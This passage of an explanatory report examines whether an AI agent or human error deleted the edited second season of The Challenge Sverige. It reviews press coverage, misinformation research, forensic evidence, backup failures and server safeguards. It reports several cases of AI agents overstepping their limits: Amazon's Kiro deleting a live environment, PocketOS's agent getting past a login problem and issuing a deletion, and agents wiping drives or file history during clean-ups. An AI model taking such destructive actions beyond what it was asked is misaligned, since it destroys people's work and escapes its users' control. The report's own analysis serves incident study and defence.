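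- Elmelund's premiere date of 22 September was presumably a slip for 22 November.
- TechRadar described the show as one of Sweden's biggest, when TV4 had so far aired a single season.
- Utley's headline left out the word "Sverige", so an American reader could easily think that the original show had lost a season.
- Landymore misspelled the host's surname.
- Priestley's article has a summary line that reads as if the files were on TV4's own server rather than Mastiff's.

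None of these mistakes bears on who or what deleted the files. They suggest that the writers were working quickly from other people's text, and that a detail found in only one of these articles needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### One newspaper's sources

Örn, Elmelund, Landymore and Prada link to the same Aftonbladet article. TechRadar, Tom's Hardware, Euronews and Priestley credit the newspaper by name. None of them cites their own source at Mastiff or anyone else who saw what happened on the server, so the claim about the agent still depends on what people told Aftonbladet.

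A calculation with invented numbers shows why the repetition adds nothing. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether an agent deleted the season, and thinks a report like Aftonbladet's is three times as likely to appear if an agent did it as if no agent did. After reading the report, the reader should put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. A second report, from different people who had examined the server themselves, might multiply the odds by three again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. Ten articles that retell the first report leave the odds at 3 to 1, because once Aftonbladet had published, those articles would have appeared whether or not its sources were right. (The calculation leaves out TV4's denial, which pulls the other way.)

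Catalogues such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor have the same limitation, because they build their entries largely from published news reports. An entry about the Swedish season would reflect the coverage without adding evidence about Mastiff's server.

TV4's denial reached the world through the same newspaper, and Landymore and Priestley both quote it from there.

### How the correction reached readers

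Several writers included the denial in articles that had already told the AI version. Tom's Hardware opened by stating as fact that an AI agent had deleted months of work. A paragraph later, it reported that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor". In Futurism, Landymore introduced Lindqvist's denial as an attempt to shift some of the blame away from AI, which gave readers a reason to distrust it.

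The clearest corrections came as new articles. By 19 October C21Media, an international television trade magazine, had a headline attributing the delay to human error "rather than rogue AI". Priestley's piece made the same correction on the 19th, five days after the first report. Both magazines are written for people who make and broadcast television, so the correction was well placed to reach other production companies. Readers who had learned of the deletion from Futurism or CinemaBlend would have had little reason to open either magazine.

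Priestley's headline, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also goes further than the evidence. It states as fact that no AI was involved, but that finding comes from TV4's own investigation, as the article makes clear, and TV4 is a party to the dispute. Örn's headline, five days earlier, had likewise stated the unnamed sources' version as fact.

### What readers are likely to remember

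Ecker, Lewandowsky, Chang and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, tested how misleading headlines affect people who read the full article by giving participants the same articles under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly over the past year but fallen much further over the past decade, and its headline emphasized either the rise or the fall. Participants better remembered the details that matched their headline. If the same is true of the Swedish story, a reader of Tom's Hardware will remember the unsupervised agent more easily than the sentence about the human factor.

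People can also keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had participants read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less when the messages gave another cause, such as arson.

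On average, misinformation still has a small effect after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had removed the effect completely. Corrections worked less well when people had met the misinformation several times or when time had passed before the correction, and better when the correction came from the source of the misinformation.

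Based on these findings, TV4's denial had a mixed chance of being believed. Aftonbladet published it, which should have helped with the paper's own readers, but many people abroad will have seen the AI version more than once before they saw any denial. Lindqvist did offer another cause, "the human factor", but that explanation includes no specific person or action and is much harder to picture than an AI agent emptying a server.

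In the experiments, the researchers knew which information was false because they had written it themselves, but nobody outside Mastiff and TV4 has established whether the AI claim is false. A reader who remembers only that an AI deleted the season has mistaken an unproven claim for a settled one, though the claim may be true.

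## What is known about the cause, and what evidence would settle it

Aftonbladet's sources and TV4 agree that the edit disappeared from Mastiff's side and that nobody could restore it. The argument is about the deletion itself, for which there are three main explanations:

- A person deleted the files without any AI, for instance by selecting the wrong folder.
- A person used an AI tool that deleted them, either because the person told it to or because someone had set it up badly.
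- An AI agent deleted them although nobody had asked for a deletion, as happened at PocketOS, where the agent was trying to get past a login problem.

The last two overlap. Antigravity's user asked it to delete a cache, and it deleted a whole drive. Whether that counts as a misused tool or as an agent acting on its own depends on how closely the agent's command has to match the user's request.

All three explanations also involve a human mistake, because an agent can only delete a season if somebody has connected it to the server and given it the rights to do so. "Human error" therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the relevant part of TV4's answer is the part about AI.

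### What TV4's denial rules out

| Statement | A person without AI | A person using an AI tool | An agent, unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftonbladet's sources: Mastiff let in an AI agent, which deleted the project | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
| Ternstedt: a technical fault | Fits loosely | Fits | Fits |
| Lindqvist: no AI agent "acted independently" | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| Lindqvist: "human factor", "not AI" | Fits | Fits only if "not AI" means that the AI was not to blame | Contradicts |
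| TV4's investigation, as Priestley reports it: no AI involved | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts |

In Örn's summary, the sources did not mention what anyone had told the agent to do. Lindqvist denied that an agent had acted independently, but the sources had not clearly claimed that one had. If an employee gave an agent a careless instruction, the sources and Lindqvist could both have been telling the truth.

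Landymore argued that "human factor" and "not AI" don't rule out AI involvement. Lindqvist's remark that most production companies now use AI gives this reading some support, because she could have said instead that Mastiff had no agent on its server. But she then called such use a completely different matter, which most naturally means that it had nothing to do with the loss. People also tend to answer an accusation in the terms in which it was made, so someone asked whether an AI agent deleted a season will probably say that it wasn't an AI agent, without ruling out every other way AI might have been involved.

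Priestley's version is much stronger, since "no AI involved" would also rule out a misused AI tool, but the wording is Priestley's, not a quotation from TV4. Priestley was probably describing the investigation that Tom's Hardware mentioned on 15 October, and may have stated the same finding more firmly. If TV4 had learned more since then, the article would probably include some detail, such as what the person did.

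Based on these statements, deletion by a person without AI is slightly better supported than the other two explanations, because it is the plainest reading of what a named executive said. Misuse of an AI tool would reconcile nearly everyone's accounts, but nobody has described such an event. Tom's Hardware's guess that the agent managed files has no reported basis. The least supported explanation is that an agent deleted the season without being asked, although most of the headlines suggested it.

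### Amazon's "user error"

Eight months earlier, Amazon had used almost the same words as Lindqvist about an outage in which an AI tool did play a part.

The outage happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing its sources, reported in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro then decided to delete and rebuild the environment, meaning the whole setup in which the service ran. The outage lasted 13 hours.

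In a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said that someone had set up a role (a bundle of permissions) incorrectly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

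The two versions conflict less than they seem to. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither describes what Kiro did nor denies that it deleted the environment. The newspaper's headline made the outage sound far larger than it was. By Amazon's account, it affected one service, which customers use to view their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The two sides directly contradict each other only about another outage. Several employees told the newspaper that it involved another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, but Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

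Amazon was right that permissions mattered, because a narrower role would have stopped Kiro. The role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why Kiro responded to the problem by deleting a working environment, which an engineer with the same rights might never have considered. A senior AWS employee, quoted by The Decoder, said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". The employee was criticizing the engineers as much as the agent, which fits "user error" quite well.

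Amazon used the term even more loosely in March, when it published another correction after reports about outages on its shopping site. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates the correction to 11 March. Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Further down, it explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune reported that internal documents had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but according to CNBC someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon also noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first assertions.

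So a company can say "user error" and "not AI" when an AI agent issued the destructive command, and "unrelated to AI" when an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. This makes Landymore's reading of TV4's answer realistic.

TV4 may not have used the words in the same way. Amazon develops Kiro and had a commercial reason to avoid linking it to an outage, whereas TV4 was not defending an AI product of its own. Amazon was also describing its own systems two months after the event and could draw on an internal review, while TV4 was describing another company's server on the day the accusation appeared.

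### What each party could know and had at stake

Mastiff was in the best position to know what happened, because the server, the accounts and the employees were Mastiff's. It had probably also had more time than TV4 to look into the loss. TV4 could still have got a reliable answer within a few hours on 14 October if Mastiff had already worked out the cause and was willing to share it.

Mastiff also had the most to lose. Giving an agent the power to delete a finished season would look worse than an ordinary employee mistake, because it would suggest that someone had taken a risk the press had been writing about for more than a year. Other broadcasters might then ask where else the company was using agents. But Mastiff also had a possible incentive to blame an AI product, since doing so could have moved some of the responsibility to its supplier.

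TV4 had less reason to prefer one explanation. The loss happened at its supplier in either case, and Lindqvist was willing to say that "their backup" had failed. TV4 did need Mastiff to finish the new edit, and Lindqvist said that most production companies use AI, so a scandal about an AI agent could have raised questions about TV4's other programmes. But a false denial would have been risky, because anyone who had worked on the season could have contradicted it, and some people with inside knowledge had just talked to Aftonbladet. This is a good reason to take the denial seriously, at least as something Lindqvist believed.

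If the unnamed sources worked for Mastiff, they risked their jobs by talking, and people seldom do that for a story they think is false. They may still have been wrong, for example if they knew that Mastiff had recently connected an agent to the server and assumed that it was responsible. A source might also have disliked the use of AI at work or wanted to protect a colleague. Anonymity spares the sources embarrassment if the claim turns out to be false. Aftonbladet would be embarrassed, but an AI agent made for a much bigger story than an employee who deleted the wrong folder.

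Priestley's article of 19 October appears to be the latest published report on the cause. By early December 2026, no log, named witness or technical account of the deletion had emerged since.

### How an investigator would tell the explanations apart

An investigator would start with the server's audit log, which records which account did what to which file, and when. Such a log may not exist. Windows, for example, records the deletion of individual files only if an administrator has turned this on for the folders concerned. Older entries are also lost when the log fills up, so the investigator would copy the log first, along with the records on every computer that had access to the season.

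The log below is invented, as are the names in it. It shows what an investigator might find for a season of 20 episodes.

| Time | Account | Computer | Action | Folder or file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:42:07 | editor3 | SUITE-3 | Open | season2 |
| 18:42:16 | editor3 | SUITE-3 | Open | season2/projects |
| 18:42:41 | editor3 | SUITE-3 | Delete | season2/projects/episode01 |
| 18:42:41 | editor3 | SUITE-3 | Delete | season2/projects/episode02 |
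| 18:42:41–42 | editor3 | SUITE-3 | Delete | 17 more project files |
| 18:42:42 | editor3 | SUITE-3 | Delete | season2/projects/episode20 |

The log records that the account "editor3" deleted the project files, but several people or programs may share an account, so the entry doesn't establish that the editor who uses it was responsible. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools were treated as an extension of the operator and had the same permissions. On a file server set up that way, the log entry would be the same whether the agent or the employee deleted the files. A production company could tell the two apart only if it had given the agent its own account beforehand.

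If the account was shared, the investigator would examine the computer, SUITE-3. A file server usually records which computer a request came from but not which program on that computer sent it. The computer's records may show who was logged in and which programs were running at 18:42. Door pass records and work schedules can help establish whether anyone was sitting at it.

The speed of the deletions is weak evidence that an agent was responsible. A person deleting files one at a time could not remove twenty in about a second, but a person deleting the folder that contains them could. In September's Claude Code case, a person who had started the same clean-up by hand would have deleted the files as fast as the agent did. The log entries before the deletion are a little more useful, because an agent often lists a series of folders at intervals of a few seconds, whereas a person may browse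 less regularly, open a file or pause. None of this evidence would settle the cause by itself.

If an agent was involved, its record would be the most valuable evidence. For each session, programs of this kind commonly save the user's request, the model's text, and every command, along with its result and whether the user approved it. The company that supplies the model may also have a copy. The investigator would look for a delete command at 18:42:41, after allowing for any difference between the two computers' clocks. The model's later explanation of its reasons would be much weaker evidence than the command.

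With the invented log, the same six rows could belong to any of the three explanations:

- SUITE-3 has no record of an agent session that evening, and the editor remembers deleting a folder that looked like an old copy. A person deleted the files without AI.
- At 18:41 the editor typed "delete the projects folder, we have moved it", and the agent did so. The folder had not been moved. A person used an AI tool, and the mistake was in the instruction.
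- At 18:41 the editor typed "tidy up the season folder before the sound mix". The agent listed the folders, took the project files for leftovers and deleted them without asking. Nobody had requested that deletion.

Even if the agent chose which files to delete, TV4 could describe the deletion as human error, because someone would have given the agent the editor's rights and let it run without approval. Only the agent's record would show that the editor had not chosen the files.

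The backup system's logs would provide a separate check on the deletion. A nightly backup job typically records how many files it found and whether it copied them. If it found 20 project files on Monday night and none on Tuesday night, the deletion happened in between. The logs could also show whether the account that deleted the edit had changed the backup settings, in which case the investigator would examine both failures as a single event. A mirroring job, which makes one folder identical to another, could also have caused the loss. If somebody sets it up in the wrong direction, it can replace a full folder with an empty one, and the edit would be lost through human error without any person or agent choosing to delete it.

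These records could miss one kind of AI involvement. If an employee had asked a chatbot how to free up space and then typed the command it suggested, the records from the server and the computer would show only that a person had entered the command. Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki was of this type. To find out, the investigator would need the employee's chat history or an honest answer from the employee.

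An administrator with sufficient rights can usually alter or delete a log, so a copy that the server sent to another machine at the time would be more convincing than one kept on the server. A report from an outside specialist would also be more convincing than one from Mastiff or TV4, because both companies have an interest in the result.

Mastiff could answer most of the question by stating which program issued the delete command and whether any AI agent had access to the server at the time. If no agent had access, Aftonbladet's sources were wrong about the agent. Neither company would have to publish its logs or name an employee.

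## The failed backup, the re-edit and the safeguards that were missing

The only technical fault TV4 named was that the production company's backup had not worked. That fault explains the size of the loss better than the deletion does. With a good copy from the night before, Mastiff would have lost about a day's work and probably kept its premiere date, whether a person or an agent had emptied the folder. Nobody has published an explanation of how the backup failed.

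### How a backup fails unnoticed

A backup job is a program that copies files on a schedule, usually at night. Nobody needs the copies in daily work, so a job can go months without making a usable copy before anyone notices.

Some backup jobs stop working because the backup disk fills up or a password expires. They then fail every night and send warnings to a mailbox that nobody reads. Other jobs run without errors but leave files out. A job set up at the start of a production, when the server holds only recordings, may never include the project folder that the editors create a month later. Some editing programs, including DaVinci Resolve, can also keep projects in a database separate from the footage, so even a job that copies every footage folder can miss the edit.

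People often mistake synchronisation, or mirroring, for backup. It protects against a broken disk but not against a mistake. If someone deletes 20 project files at 18:42, the mirroring job may delete the copies at 18:43, and both sets are then lost unless the job also keeps old versions.

A copy is also unsafe if the same login can delete both it and the original, as the developer Craig learned when an agent's clean-up destroyed the file history along with the files. Some copies are unusable, for example because the tape is unreadable or the only person who knew the encryption password has left. People can discover this only by trying to restore the files.

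GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, published an account of a data loss caused by human error and a failed backup. On 31 January 2017 an engineer meant to clear a database folder on a standby server but cleared it on the live one. Only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes remained when the engineer stopped the command. The regular backup had been failing because two versions of the database software did not match, and a mail server had rejected the warnings. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy an engineer happened to have made for testing six hours earlier. No AI was involved, so TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup is an ordinary one.

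Landymore quotes Lindqvist as saying that everything has to be recut from scratch, which gives a small clue about Mastiff's backup. If a nightly backup had worked until September and then stopped, Mastiff would still have had the September version of the season. Taken literally, "from scratch" suggests a fault that left no older version, such as a backup that never covered the folder or broke before editing began, a synchronised copy that lost the files too, or a restore that did not work. But Lindqvist was answering a reporter's question about a delay and may have used the phrase loosely.

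### What editors can rebuild from

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the server's index. The data stay on the disks until the server overwrites them, so specialists can sometimes recover files if everyone stops using the server immediately. On a busy production server, where editors save and export all day, recovery may be possible for only a few hours. After that, the editors have to look for traces of their work elsewhere.

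The best trace is a cut list. Editing software exports these lists so that colourists and sound mixers can load the same sequence in their own programs. One common kind, the edit decision list, is plain text. Its line for a 30-second shot might look like this:

`001  CAM_A  V  C  00:12:04:00 00:12:34:00 00:00:00:00 00:00:30:00`

This is shot 1, from camera A. `V` stands for video and `C` for a straight cut. The first two times mark where the shot starts and ends in the recording, and the last two mark where it goes in the episode. The last two digits of each time count frames. An editor who still has the raw footage can load the list, and the software will put the shots back in order. A simple list omits most effects, titles and sound work, though richer formats keep some of them. If Mastiff was putting the final touches to the season, as TechRadar reported, its sound and colour specialists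 had probably already received lists for some episodes.

The next best thing is a review copy, a small video file that producers send to the broadcaster for comments, often with the recording's timecode printed in the picture. Review copies are unfit to broadcast, but they show every decision the editor made. If an episode again has 660 shots, and an editor needs two minutes to find each one in the footage and trim it to match, the work takes 22 hours per episode, or 55 eight-hour days for 20 episodes. Two editors could just about do that between Aftonbladet's report and the planned premiere, not counting work on sound, colour and graphics.

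TV4 still gave up the premiere. Perhaps usable review copies existed for only a few episodes, or the sound and graphics would have taken too long to redo. The season may also have been less finished than Aftonbladet's sources suggested.

Editing programs also regularly save copies of the project file, which records what footage is used and how. Videomaker's *A documentarian’s worst nightmare* describes how such a copy rescued a 94-minute film shortly before its premiere at the DOC NYC festival. The hard drive with the project had stopped working, and a recovery shop wanted $2,000 and more than 30 days. The filmmaker then remembered an automatic copy on the computer itself. It contained the complete edit, but the filmmaker had to import all the video and sound again.

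In November 2017, Adobe, which makes the editing program Premiere Pro, deleted customers' projects during a routine clean-up of its servers. The projects were stored in the trial version of Team Projects, a service that lets several editors share a project online. According to Adobe's *Team Projects*, the deletion affected projects that nobody had changed for 40 days. Most users could restore their projects because the service also kept a copy on each editor's computer.

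Mastiff's footage survived, so one recent automatic copy of each project would have been enough to restore the edit. Whether such copies survive a deletion depends partly on where the editing program saves them by default. Premiere Pro normally puts them in a folder beside the project, so deleting the parent folder deletes them too. Avid Media Composer, its main competitor in television, normally keeps them on the editor's own computer. Nobody has reported which program Mastiff's editors used.

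Without any of these traces, the editors have only the footage, their notes and their memory, and may not end up with the same season. In Boris FX's *Art of the Cut Beast Games*, the editors of *Beast Games*, an American competition show, describe working with up to 1.7 petabytes of footage, including footage from more than a thousand cameras in the first episode. One of them, Hopkins, said that nobody could have checked every second from every angle, and that the team had stumbled upon much of what it used. *The Challenge Sverige* certainly had far fewer cameras, but even the same editor might struggle in November to find a shot they had found by luck in July.

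### Three hundred days of editing

The "many hundreds of days" of work in Örn's summary could fit between the beginning of June and the middle of October if several editors worked at the same time. If the season has 20 episodes, like the first, and each takes one editor 15 working days, the whole season takes 300 days of work. Four editors could finish that in 75 weekdays, or 15 weeks. Both the episode count and the time per episode are illustrative, since neither company has published a schedule.

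There are 28 weekdays from 14 October to the planned premiere on 22 November, if one counts the 14th itself. Dividing 300 by 28 gives 10.7, so the production would have needed 11 editors. The number rises quickly if each episode takes longer:

| Editor-days per episode | Editor-days for 20 episodes | Editors needed to finish in 28 weekdays | Editors needed to finish in 80 weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
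| 15 | 300 | 11 | 4 |
| 30 | 600 | 22 | 8 |
| 45 | 900 | 33 | 12 |

Even the figure of 11 is too low, because the broadcaster also has to approve the episodes and the specialists have to redo the sound and colour. If that takes the last ten weekdays, the editors have 18 left for cutting. If the four original editors return and each new editor spends the first five days getting to know the footage, the original four contribute 4 × 18 = 72 editor-days and each newcomer contributes 13. Covering the remaining 228 takes 18 newcomers, which makes 22 editors in all. Mastiff would have had to find them, and computers for them, in the middle of the autumn season.

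On the other hand, the original editors would work faster if they remembered the first cut. If they need only two thirds of the time, the recut takes 200 editor-days instead of 300. Four of them starting on 14 October would finish in 50 weekdays, just before Christmas. At their original speed, they would finish in late January if they took no holidays. Either way, a 2027 premiere is about what one would expect from a team of normal size. Mastiff may also have started before 14 October, since it knew of the loss before Aftonbladet did.

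TV4 does not appear to have announced a new date. A current list of the company's announcements, at the bottom of an old press release about Olympic rights (TV4, 2024), has 15 items from 8 October to 27 November 2026. None is about *The Challenge Sverige* or its postponement. This is only weak evidence against a spring premiere, because TV4 would not normally have announced a February premiere yet. It announced the new season of *Förrädarna* six days before it started, and the longest notice in the list for a single series with an exact date is 41 days, for a new version of *Baywatch* on 7 January.

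### The deletion of *Toy Story 2*

Pixar nearly lost *Toy Story 2* in 1998, also through a deletion followed by a failed backup. Ed Catmull, a Pixar co-founder, describes the incident in *Creativity, Inc.* (2014). Somebody ran `/bin/rm -r -f *` on the system that held the film. This command deletes everything in the current folder, including its subfolders, without asking for confirmation. Staff looking at the cowboy Woody's files saw his hat disappear, then his boots, then the rest of him. About 90% of the film was gone within seconds.

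Oren Jacob, a technical director on the film, stopped the deletion by having a colleague unplug the machine. Pixar then turned to its backups and found they had not been working properly. Jacob later told The Next Web that the backup had outgrown its storage. The error log was on the same full disk, which had no room to record the error.

Catmull writes that redoing the work would have taken 30 people a year. But Galyn Susman, the supervising technical director, had a copy of the film on her computer at home, where she was working after recently having a baby. She and Jacob drove the computer, wrapped in blankets, to the studio. The copy was not completely up to date, and the staff had to compare tens of thousands of files to find the right versions.

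Susman's computer served as an unintended backup because it was in another building, where the command could not reach it. An editor at Mastiff might have saved the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* in the same way by taking its project files home on a disk, although many productions forbid this for fear of leaks.

Pixar afterwards repaired its backup system and made the deletion command harder to use, and neither change depended on who had typed the command. Catmull says the company did not try to find out who it was.

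### Safeguards on the server

Safeguards on the server work whether a person or a program sends the delete command. Since nobody could restore the season, Mastiff evidently had no usable protected copy of its project files. Its permissions and rules for deleting files are unknown.

**Narrow permissions.** The American standards agency NIST lists "least privilege", or giving each account only the rights its task requires, in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Editors can usually delete whatever they can change, so permissions cannot prevent every accident, but they can limit the damage. For example, an editor with access only to episode 12 cannot delete the other episodes. Once the broadcaster has approved an episode, an administrator can make its folder read-only, which could protect much of a season five weeks before its premiere. An agent should have its own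 account, with narrower access than the employee who uses it.

With **delayed deletion**, the server moves deleted files to a hidden folder and erases them only after, say, 30 days. Deleting files then no longer frees space immediately, which is a problem for footage but hardly matters for project files. The delay also has to cover every way of deleting files. Railway's covered deletions made through its dashboard but not the direct request that PocketOS's agent sent.

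**Snapshots.** A snapshot records the state of a folder at one moment. To make one, the server lists the blocks of data that make up the files and stops reusing those blocks. Later changes go elsewhere on the disk, so the server doesn't have to copy everything. If a server takes a snapshot every hour and an editor deletes the project folder at 18:42, an administrator can restore the 18:00 version in minutes, and the editors lose 42 minutes of work. However, a snapshot normally sits on the same disks as the files, so it doesn't help if the disks fail, and an account with enough rights can delete it.

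Some storage systems prevent anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a backup before a set date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that backup services reject or delay requests to delete copies, in its principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups. The principles were written to protect against criminals, but the same protection stops an AI agent that has found a password with broad permissions. A tape on a shelf gives similar protection, because no command can reach it. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from the American agency CISA also recommends keeping backups offline.

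**Approval before mass deletion.** A server or storage program can require a second person to approve any command that deletes more than a set number of files. NIST's catalogue includes such a control for deleting backups. The second person needs to see what would be deleted, such as "20 project files, last changed today", because an editor who mistakes a folder for an old copy may well convince a colleague too. The check also has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can use the second person's login can approve its own request.

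**Regular restore tests.** A restore test is the only one of these safeguards that reveals that a backup job stopped in August. Someone has to restore an episode on a computer with no connection to the production server, open the project, check that it includes yesterday's changes and export a minute of video. A warning when the job has not reported success for a day is also useful, since a job that never starts cannot send an error message. CISA tells organisations to test their backups regularly, and in 2020 Swedish security authorities included making backups and testing whether the data can be read back in their ten recommended measures.

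The film and television industry's own backup rules focus on the recordings. Netflix tells its productions to follow the 3-2-1 rule for camera and sound files, which means keeping three copies on two kinds of storage, with one of them kept elsewhere. SVT's *Technical Specification 1 Production and Field Backup* (2025) covers copying and backing up material on location, for recorded programmes that the Swedish public broadcaster's own post-production department handles. It does not bind TV4 or Mastiff, but it shows that backup was a familiar requirement in Swedish television a year before the loss. The emphasis on recordings is sensible, because nobody can film a competition twice. But it can also leave the edit less protected, and at Mastiff it was the recordings that survived.

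Protecting the edit as well would have taken little storage or time. If each of the 20 project files takes up 200 megabytes (an assumption), a complete set is 4 gigabytes, and a single 500-gigabyte disk could hold a separate copy from each of 120 nights. A restore test of one hour a week would take 17 hours over four months, compared with 2,400 hours for the 300 editor-days in the example. On those figures, the tests would save at least as much time as they take, on average, if they reduce the chance of losing the whole edit by at least 0.7 percentage points.
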